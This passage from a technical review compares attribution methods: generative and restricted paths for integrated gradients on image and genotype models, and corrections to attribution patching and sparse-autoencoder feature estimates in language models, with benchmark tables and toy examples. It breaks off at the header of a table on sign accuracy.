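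Many images could produce an even prediction, including adversarial ones that still look like the original object. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore add penalties that favour smooth images and smooth changes. In their comparisons, removing these penalties made most scores worse. The method may also stop before the prediction is completely even, in which case its scores explain the difference from the image it reached.

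Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. On five of the six, FRInGe had the best average for a score that measures how well the sizes of attributions match changes in the model's confidence as pixels are inserted. On ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the best of the ten other methods was Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path goes from a blurred image to a sharp one. Martino and Tschiatschek note that their tests also removed pixels by blurring, which probably helped that method. This problem recurs in comparisons of paths, because a path can do well simply by resembling the test.

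### Keeping only gradients with the same sign

Another approach keeps the path but discards some of the gradients along it. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) compares the gradient at each point on the path with the gradient at the input. For a given feature, a point counts only if the two derivatives have the same sign and the one at the input is larger in magnitude. The rule is meant to exclude points where the feature is not actually between absent and present.

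The first term of the toy function from the start of the report, x² − 4x, shows the effect on signs. At x = 3, its contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is −3. Its derivative, 2x − 4, is negative until x reaches 2 and then rises to +2 at the input. The rule discards the part of the path before x = 2 and keeps the rest, which gives +1. The sign now matches that of the derivative at the input, but it is wrong for the contribution relative to the baseline.

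The rule can also bring back the saturation problem. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the derivative at the input is zero, so no other derivative can be smaller in magnitude. The score is therefore 0, although ordinary integrated gradients correctly gives 1.

Akhtar and Jalwana do not use a zero baseline themselves. They look for a baseline that differs from the input by at least a set amount at every pixel but produces almost the same outputs. The aim is to stay within the region where a ReLU network is linear with the same weights as at the input. They prove that the scores are then complete and depend on the input only through that region. But if the gradient is the same all along the line, integrated gradients reduces to

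IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × gᵢ

This is the local gradient multiplied by a displacement, so it contains no information about how the model behaves further away. Akhtar and Jalwana report consistent improvements over earlier methods on several datasets and models. The toy examples suggest that any such improvement comes from measuring the model's behavior more locally, not from estimating the contribution relative to a distant baseline more accurately.

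### Separating the baseline from the path

Most of the generative methods change the baseline and the path at the same time. A better score than integrated gradients with a black baseline could come from either change. In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger published a test designed to separate the two. They write any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

γ(t) = (1 − t)b + tx + ξ(t)

The deviation ξ is zero at both ends of the path. A method then consists of a rule for choosing b and a rule for choosing ξ, and an experiment can change either rule while keeping the other fixed.

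With exact optimal transport under squared distance, every noise image travels to its photograph in a straight line, so ξ is zero. The method then reduces to ordinary integrated gradients with a specially chosen baseline, as Zhang and colleagues also say. Any curve in a learned flow therefore departs from the ideal that motivates transport paths.

Kavak and Wachinger found further problems in two methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The published procedure for DDPath leaves out the distance moved at each step. For f(x) = x, it therefore returns 1 for any endpoints, even though f changes by only 1/2 between 0 and 1/2. DiffIG steers its paths with a model trained on the same insertion and deletion measure used in its published evaluation. In those results, it still reached 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off.

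#### The set-up

The test covered photographs from three datasets: 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs from Oxford-IIIT Pet, and 1,020 of flowers from Flowers-102. Kavak and Wachinger used two classifiers on each dataset, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, and explained only images that the classifier had identified correctly. The generative paths came from two models, the flow model PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. Both models' paths start from noise, but the diffusion model's paths are naturally more curved.

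They tested four hypotheses:

1. **Curvature is unnecessary.** They replaced each generated path with a straight line between the same two endpoints.
2. **Matching a baseline to its image is unnecessary.** Running a generator backwards gives each photograph its own noise image. They shuffled these noise images among the photographs and used straight lines.
3. **The generator is unnecessary.** They drew a random value for every pixel from a normal distribution, limited the values to the valid range, and followed a straight line from that image.
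4. **Averaging over baselines helps more than averaging over paths.** They compared straight lines from 16 random baselines with 16 paths from a single random baseline. On these paths, each pixel moves steadily towards its final value but on its own random schedule.

The experiments used nine metrics. Five measure faithfulness: deletion, insertion, and three correlations between attributions and changes in the output. Three measure whether the highest scores fall on the object, and the last measures whether the map changes with the class it is meant to explain. The flower photographs have no object outlines, so the three object metrics could not be computed for them, which left 48 statistical tests per comparison. In the table, "simpler" means the straight, shuffled or random version, except in the last row, where it means straight lines from many baselines.

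| Comparison | Generator | Simpler version better | No difference detected | Other version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or generated path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled or matched baselines | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled or matched baselines | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One random baseline or full generative method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
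| One random baseline or full generative method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 baselines or 16 paths | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

#### Curves and matched baselines

For the diffusion model, straightening the paths improved deletion, insertion and one of the correlations for every combination of dataset and classifier.

The result for PixelDiT was more even. Of the 48 tests, 13 favoured the curved path, 10 favoured the straight line and 25 detected no difference. Kavak and Wachinger emphasise that 35 did not favour the curve, but 38 did not favour the line. The curved paths did better on all six tests of monotonicity correlation, which compares the ranking of groups of pixels with the effects of altering them. The straight lines did better on all six tests of whether the map depends on the class. On deletion, the averages were almost the same, at 0.136 for the curves and 0.137 for the lines.

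A test that detects no difference does not prove that two methods are equally good, as Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge. They did not specify how small a difference must be for two methods to count as equivalent. The evidence supports the claim that curved paths have no consistent advantage, but not that curvature never matters.

Giving each photograph another photograph's noise image as its baseline improved the deletion score in all 12 comparisons. Over all metrics, shuffling the baselines this way did better in 33 of 96 tests and worse in 7. This was surprising because shuffling should have made the explanations worse if a photograph's own noise image were an especially good reference. One possible reason for the improvement is that a recovered noise image keeps traces of its photograph, which would make it a poorer stand-in for missing information, but the experiment did not test this.

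#### Averaging over random baselines

The best method overall was the average over 16 random baselines, which Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian IG. Its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its average output for the 16 baselines. It came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The table shows four of them, averaged over datasets and classifiers. The correlation column gives the correlation between the total signed attribution of random groups of pixel values and the fall in the output when those values are replaced. The last column shows how similar the maps for the correct class and a random class are.

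| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Guided path, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.612 |
| Baselines from the dataset | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
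| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
| Straight line, 1 random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 16 paths, 1 random baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| Straight lines, 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Replacing a black baseline with a single random one more than halved the deletion score. A black baseline hides dark objects such as a ski mask because their pixels nearly match it, whereas hardly any pixel exactly matches a random baseline. Averaging over several random baselines also reduces the effect of chance.

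Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated, but their results suggest that paths can make a difference. With one random baseline, replacing a single straight line with 16 staggered paths raised the insertion score from 0.347 to 0.417. The guided path also did better than the straight line from the same black baseline on seven of the nine average scores. The narrower conclusion is that paths from these two generators did not justify the extra computation, and that averaging over baselines helped more than averaging over the staggered paths.

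The comparison with a black baseline may also somewhat favour the random baselines. The faithfulness tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey for ImageNet. The random baselines are also centred on mid-grey, so their attribution scores describe a change similar to the one made in the test. This matters less when comparing straight and curved paths, because both start from the same noise image.

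All five faithfulness metrics also rely on altered images, so they share the problems described for removal tests. The three metrics based on object outlines avoid this, but a network may use the background, so a map confined to the object is not necessarily correct. None of the nine metrics measures how often an individual pixel's attribution has the right sign. The correlation in the table comes closest because it uses signed scores. The best method reached 0.207, well ahead of the others, but its scores still only weakly predicted how the output would change.

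#### What the path methods' authors found

Zhang and colleagues had already run a smaller version of the first comparison in the revised text of their own paper. On a subset of CIFAR-10, they compared a flow path with a straight line between the same endpoints. They also included ordinary integrated gradients with its original baseline:

| Method | Deletion to black (lower is better) | Deletion to blur (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
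|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow path | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Straight line, same endpoints as the flow | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

They concluded that the curve had no consistent advantage and that the learned baseline probably accounted for much of the improvement. The two groups therefore agree about curvature but differ on whether each image needs its own matched baseline. The smaller test could not settle this because it included no shuffled or random baselines.

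Zhang and colleagues present least movement as one reasonable principle for choosing a path, but do not claim it is the best for every purpose. They also value stability across separately trained flows, which Kavak and Wachinger did not measure. This instability arises only because the method uses a trained flow, whereas a fixed baseline with a straight line gives the same map every time.

Kavak and Wachinger limit their conclusions to flow and diffusion models that work directly with pixels. They did not test paths through the codes of an autoencoder, such as the paths of Zaher and colleagues. Those paths run between decoded images, whereas all the generated paths in the test began with noise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a path that stayed close to realistic images throughout would give better attributions.

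### Paths through observed genotypes

Straight-line paths have a more basic problem when the inputs are categories. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a genetic variant, and many models look up a learned vector for each of these three values. There is no vector for 0.5 copies, so the model has no output or gradient there. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) therefore integrates between the learned vectors, where the network can be differentiated, although the points between them still correspond to no possible genotype.

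They build a path through real people by connecting each person in the training data to the five others with the most similar genotypes, then finding the shortest route from a healthy person to the patient. The path runs in a straight line between consecutive people on the route, and the final scores are averages over several healthy starting points. An earlier method for text moves each word to the nearest real word at every step. Applied to genotypes, this makes each variant valid on its own but can produce combinations that nobody in the data has.

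They tested the idea on a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants in 217 people. Gradients on the straight line were on average 2.5 times as large as those on the path through real people's data, and varied nearly ten times as much from step to step. The two paths' rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41. This directly supports the worry about straight lines, at least in this model, although unstable gradients do not by themselves prove that the resulting scores are wrong.

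To find out which scores were better, Niwarthana and colleagues built artificial tasks from real human genetic sequences, with 30 variants that determined the outcome. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02:

| Task | Training examples | Straight line | Path through observed genotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants act separately | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
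| Variants interact | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Variants interact | 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The first row is consistent with the theory that the path makes no difference when features do not interact, although a small difference is possible because the network only approximates the true rule. When features did interact, the new path did much better than the straight line. Two methods that don't use a path achieved much of this gain. On the larger interacting task, changing one variant at a time and rerunning the model scored 0.48, and a version of SHAP that uses observed genotypes scored 0.52.

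On the real data, the method's advantage over other approaches was smaller. When the researchers removed variants one at a time, its deletion score was 0.39, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for the same version of SHAP. In a second test, which replaced each altered genotype with the nearest one in the data, the method scored 0.35. That score worsened to 0.42 when paths no longer had to pass through observed genotypes, and to 0.37 when the method used a single path instead of an average. The route therefore seemed to matter more than the averaging, unlike in the image experiments, but Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours their method.

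The path also depends on finding suitable people. To ensure that unchanged variants score zero, everyone on the path must match the healthy person and the patient wherever those two agree. On average, a patient differed from the healthy person at 612 variants, so an intermediate person would have to match both at the remaining 1,040 or so. If nobody qualifies, the method falls back to a direct line between the two. The paper notes that similar genotypes in the data do not guarantee a valid path.

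With 200 training examples, close to the size of the real study, even the best method identified few of the planted variants. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore advise against treating the rankings from their Parkinson's model as a reliable list of causes. Their deletion and insertion tests rank variants by the size of the attribution, so these tests do not show whether the method correctly separates variants that raise predicted risk from those that lower it.

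## Language models: errors in gradient estimates of patching

Researchers usually apply activation patching to a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, or to the neurons of its MLP layers, which process each token separately. A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should, for example, complete "When Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann".

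The replacement activation comes from a second prompt, such as one with the names swapped, and the researcher records the change in a score, such as the logit difference between the two names. Patching measures a finite effect directly, but every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

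Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from one gradient. If a is a component's activation on the first prompt, a′ its activation on the second, and M the score, then

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ, where δ = a′ − a

Two forward passes provide the activations and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component. The estimate is again a first-order approximation, and the second prompt determines the size of the change.

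### How the sign can reverse

Suppose a component's activation is a single number a, the score is M(a) = a − a², and patching changes a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 1 × 2 = +2. The true effect is M(2) − M(0) = −2, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

The result also depends on which prompt comes first. When the prompts are swapped, the gradient at 2 is −3 and the change is −2, so the estimate is +6 and the true effect is +2. The estimate now has the correct sign but is three times too large.

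To see what is missing, we can follow the score along the straight line from a to a′ and keep one more term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how the score curves in the direction of the patch. In the example H is −2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × (−2) × 2 = −4. Adding it to the estimate gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is exact because the score in the example is quadratic and leaves no remainder.

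Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

|δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

which is 8/4 = 2 in the example. Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. Above 1, the second-order term is larger than the estimate itself, so the sign reverses if the two terms have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, the estimate is only too small. For M(a) = a + a², the score is also 2, but the estimate of +2 has the correct sign and the true effect is +6.

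### Errors before and after correction

Software can compute Hδ without building the whole matrix by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ. Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, completing facts, and Greater-Than, in which the model should complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The second prompt had the names swapped in IOI and one token randomized in the other tasks.

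The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of measured effects, for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects. The integrated gradients column uses each head's gradient averaged over ten points between a and a′.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
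| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for a quadratic approximation.

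This can happen with a saturating function such as M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ. Suppose a changes from 0 to 3. The true effect is +0.95 and the first-order estimate is +3. The second-order term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. The remedy is to divide the change into K equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is +0.88. If the curvature does not change too abruptly along the way, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

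Large errors remained on the factual tasks, and curvature may not be the only cause. By completeness, integrated gradients for one head at a time should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M IOI, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

Computing a second-order correction separately for each head also takes more computation than measuring the effect exactly. Activation patching takes one forward pass per head, while the correction takes at least one backward pass per head. Integrated gradients with ten points takes ten backward passes per head, or 10,240 per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

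The appendix describes a faster version, which computes Hδ once for all components together and gives each component its part, but those parts include interactions between components. For example, if M(a₁, a₂) = a₁a₂ and both activations change from 0 to 1, patching either one alone has no effect, but the shared calculation adds ½ to each estimate. Zhang and Wang count compute per head when they compare accuracy, but their timings (2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, against 0.8 for attribution patching) fit the shared version.

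### The source of the curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to a patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

Their other results suggest that the activation function matters more than this implies. The median error of attribution patching was about 35% when they patched neurons in two Pythia models just before the activation function, and 4% to 6% when they patched just after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so the activation function probably accounts for most of the difference. The local correction they tested used the activation function's second derivative without multiplying it by the neuron's effect on the score, which could partly explain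 why the correction performed poorly.

Researchers who want to measure a neuron's effect can therefore avoid much of the error by patching its output instead of its input. The second-order correction then helps little, since it removed only 2% to 7% of the error after the activation function, compared with 56% to 67% before it.

### Flagging bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could detect estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, but only about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is thus more useful for confirming that an estimate is within 50% than for identifying bad estimates.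 It was much more accurate without the quarter of components that had the smallest effects.

Correcting a flagged estimate improved it for a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. The head's measured effect on IOI was 0.77, the seventh largest of 144. The attribution patching estimate had the right sign but was only 0.17, which ranked the head 27th. The reliability score was 1.32. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

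### Saturated attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues had earlier identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and built a modified method, AtP\*, to address them.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and a score difference of 6, the first token's weight is 0.9975. Small changes to the scores hardly change this weight, so the gradient is close to zero. If patching changes the difference to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.03. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers that follow. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

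The second source of error is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to +0.1, and overestimating it by 20% changes the total to −0.8. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This makes the method less likely to miss an important component, but the final score has no sign.

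In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the attention fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Kramár and colleagues wanted to find important components quickly and then measure them exactly, so they evaluated how well the estimates ranked components, not whether the estimates had accurate signs or sizes.

### Changed backward rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. On the backward pass, RelP treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Where a layer multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit.

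RelP also changes the rule for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. GELU multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats Φ(x) as constant. RelP's coefficient is therefore the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve, while the gradient is the slope of the curve at that point. The two can have opposite signs. At x = −1.5, the gradient is −0.13 and RelP's coefficient is +0.07. RelP has the correct sign if x is patched to 1, which raises the output by 0.94, but the gradient has the correct sign if x is patched to −0.8, which lowers the output by 0.07.

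On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's estimates usually correlated better with activation patching. The residual stream in the table is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Model | Component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attention outputs | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Small | MLP outputs | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | MLP outputs | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | Residual stream | 0.39 | 0.77 |
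| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | MLP outputs | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, though both methods were much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest. A high correlation does not guarantee correct signs, because adding the same amount to every estimate can change their signs without changing the correlation.

### Joint effects and circuit scores

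*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with softmax. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second token's score has no effect either, but removing both scores reduces the output to 0.

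The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the token's score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Tokens with equal g contribute nothing to the sum, and tokens with almost no weight contribute almost nothing. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax on the backward pass at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 raises the smallest weight to about 0.09 and at least doubles the gradient for the first token's score. GIM also holds normalisation factors constant and halves gradients where two signals are multiplied.

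GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together, which suits the circuit benchmark Edin and colleagues used to test it. The benchmark keeps the connections with the highest attribution scores, replaces the activations on the rest, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Because many connections change at once, two tokens that can compensate for each other may both be removed. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching.

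Activation patching changes one component at a time, so in the three-token example the correct effect of removing one score is zero, and GIM's larger estimate is an error. On the five most important heads, Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. For GPT-2 on IOI, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching.

Conversely, accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee the best circuits. Both papers report results for the same six combinations of model and task on the circuit benchmark. GIM beat the five-step correction on five of them and equalled it on the other, scoring 3.54 against 2.15 for Gemma-2-2B on IOI. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question. They also note that GIM led clearly on the measure that keeps signs, but performed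 about as well as integrated gradients on a measure that uses absolute values. This may mean that GIM better separates helpful connections from harmful ones.

GIM isn't less accurate for every component. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error over all heads of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for their own correction. The median can fall even if the errors for a few important heads grow. Zhang and Wang had to rebuild AtP\* from its description, and their account of how it handles cancellation differs from the original.

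### Correction from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents the most recent of these repairs, Guided-AP, which corrects the estimates without trying to model the source of the error. The method relies on the observation that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. It measures a small representative sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of its budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

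They tested Guided-AP on MLP neurons, with 256 exact measurements per layer. It reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for Gemma-2-9B on IOI.

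Shifting all estimates by the same amount can change the sign of a small one. If the median error is +0.03, an estimate of −0.01 becomes +0.02. The tests measured only the size of the errors, so it is unknown whether these sign changes are usually correct.

A second version of Guided-AP estimates each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts for the same task and uses it to correct the head's average effect. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI for Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head's estimate was large, so the errors found there may not have been typical.

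### Estimates of loss in trained models

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used gradients to predict how much replacing a component's activation with its average would change a model's loss. The correlations between predicted and measured changes were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, +0.11 and +0.59 in five tiny transformers trained to match brackets, and 0.05 in Pythia-70M.

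McCann's explanation is that training brings the loss close to a minimum, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. Although training adjusts weights, not activations, the gradient with respect to activations also shrinks when predictions are almost perfect. Almost any large change then makes the prediction worse, whichever way the gradient points. For example, suppose the loss is a² and a is 0.01. According to the gradient, lowering a by 1 should reduce the loss by 0.02, but it raises the loss by 0.98.

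The negative correlations are weak evidence that gradients are systematically backwards. Each came from only ten components, so all but the −0.63 could easily have arisen by chance, and the Pythia result came from six layers and eight short passages. It is safer to conclude that these gradients had little predictive value. Attribution patching did much better for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the score was a difference between two logits, which does not level off as the model becomes confident.

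Integrated gradients restored the correlation to above 0.999 in the tiny models and to 0.98 in Pythia-70M. As McCann notes, completeness guarantees this agreement if the path has enough points, so it confirms that the calculation works but provides no separate evidence about the model's mechanism.

### Activation patching as a standard

All these studies treat the measured effect of a patch or replacement as the correct answer. It is correct for that intervention, but the disc example from Grant and colleagues showed that mixing activations from two real prompts can produce a state that no prompt would produce.

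The first example in this section can illustrate the problem. Suppose the score depends on two components,

M(a, b) = a − (a − b)²

and that a and b are always equal on real prompts. With b fixed at 0, this is the earlier function a − a². Patching a from 0 to 2 therefore has a measured effect of −2, and the second-order correction reproduces it exactly. But a real prompt with a = 2 also has b = 2, so the score rises by 2. The uncorrected gradient estimates are +2 for a and 0 for b, which match the natural change. The negative effect comes entirely from a mismatch between a and b that never occurs in practice.

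Examples like this show that an estimate can agree more closely with activation patching without agreeing more closely with how the model normally works. They do not show that gradients are the better guide in general, since a gradient also describes changing one component alone. The problem should grow with the size of the patch. Liu and Chen cite work showing that patching estimates contain interaction effects that increase with the distance between the original and patched activations. In the example, the interaction is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 when both components change by 2, but only 0.02 when both change by 0.1.

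Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching can also understate a component's role when later components compensate for the change. The component's direct effect on the output, which excludes that compensation, can then be much larger than the total effect that patching measures.

Some researchers try to keep altered activations realistic. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with many intervention methods and adapted a training penalty to reduce them. In tests on artificial tasks, the penalty could make interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and Chen object that such a penalty reduces all displacement without targeting the harmful part. They also describe work that uses a diffusion model to move altered activations back towards natural ones.

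Another approach is to check whether displacement could explain a particular result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the changes from its interventions on Gemma 3 with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The cosine similarity between activations before and after patching was about 0.999 at each of two neighbouring token positions, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at the first position and −1.4% at the second. General disruption from unusual activations is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both positions. The comparison can't rule out an unusual combination of activations at the first position, because cosine similarity barely changes when activations shift slightly in a direction that matters.

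## Internal features: how often the predicted sign is right

Most tests of attribution patching measure the size of its errors or how well it ranks components, and few measure sign accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted direction of an effect matches the observed one. Two papers from October 2026 compare predicted and observed directions for sparse autoencoder features, and their results seem to conflict. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found that gradients predicted the direction more than 90% of the time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found almost no relationship between averaged attributions and the direction of the measured effects.

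A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas many of these features respond to only one. Apart from a constant, the activation at one token is approximately

h ≈ z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

where the vector dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its strength. Most strengths are zero at any given token, and none are negative. Ablating a feature subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation, and steering adds a chosen multiple ε of dⱼ. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to h, the first-order estimates of the two effects are

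ablation: −zⱼ(dⱼ · g)

steering: ε(dⱼ · g)

### What observation leaves open

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are strong when it occurs. They then ablate or steer those features, expecting the behaviour to change. Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations and outputs don't always determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

Their proof extends the off-manifold argument of Anders and colleagues to interventions. Suppose a researcher has observed the activations x₁ and x₂ on two prompts, and v is a vector of length 1 at right angles to x₁ − x₂. If F(x) is the model's output for activation x, define

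Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t × v · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero at x₁, and also at x₂ because v is at right angles to the difference between the two activations. So F and Fₜ give the same outputs on both prompts for every value of t. But steering by εv changes the output of Fₜ by εt more than it changes that of F, so a suitable t can produce any effect, positive or negative. With more prompts, the construction works whenever the average edit is not a linear combination of the differences between observed activations.

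Because the added term is linear, the result holds for finite effects as well as derivatives, even if the output curves only gently. It applies to correlations, differences between class averages and fitted slopes, since these depend only on observed activations and outputs.

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between them spanned at most ten dimensions. Typically, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside that span. This figure is partly due to the small groups, because a large and varied set of prompts could span many more directions. The theorem also doesn't limit someone who has the model's weights, because they can compute the gradient.

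A slope fitted across prompts can also give the wrong sign for the effect of an intervention. In the earlier example, the output is 2x₁ − x₂ and the two features are always equal, so a line fitted to x₂ slopes upwards, although raising x₂ alone lowers the output.

The fitted slope, however, sometimes predicts better than the gradient. In one of the paper's examples, the output is x²/4, and x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The fitted slope is 1/2 and the average of x is 1, so the slope predicts this exactly. The gradient at x = 2 is 1, so it predicts a fall of 2 on half the prompts, or 1 on average, which is twice the true effect.

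### Sign accuracy under ablation

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their tasks included naming capitals, simple arithmetic and IOI. They chose features using an importance test based on observed activations. They then differentiated the log-probability of the correct answer and measured its change when they set one feature at a time to zero at every token except the first.

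For comparison, they fitted a simple linear probe. It predicts the log-probability from how far the final token's activation points along the feature's direction, and its slope implies an effect for each ablation. The sign accuracies below exclude ablations that had no effect:

| Model | Ablations | Sign accuracy, gradient | Sign accuracy, probe | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
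|---|---|---|---|---|---|
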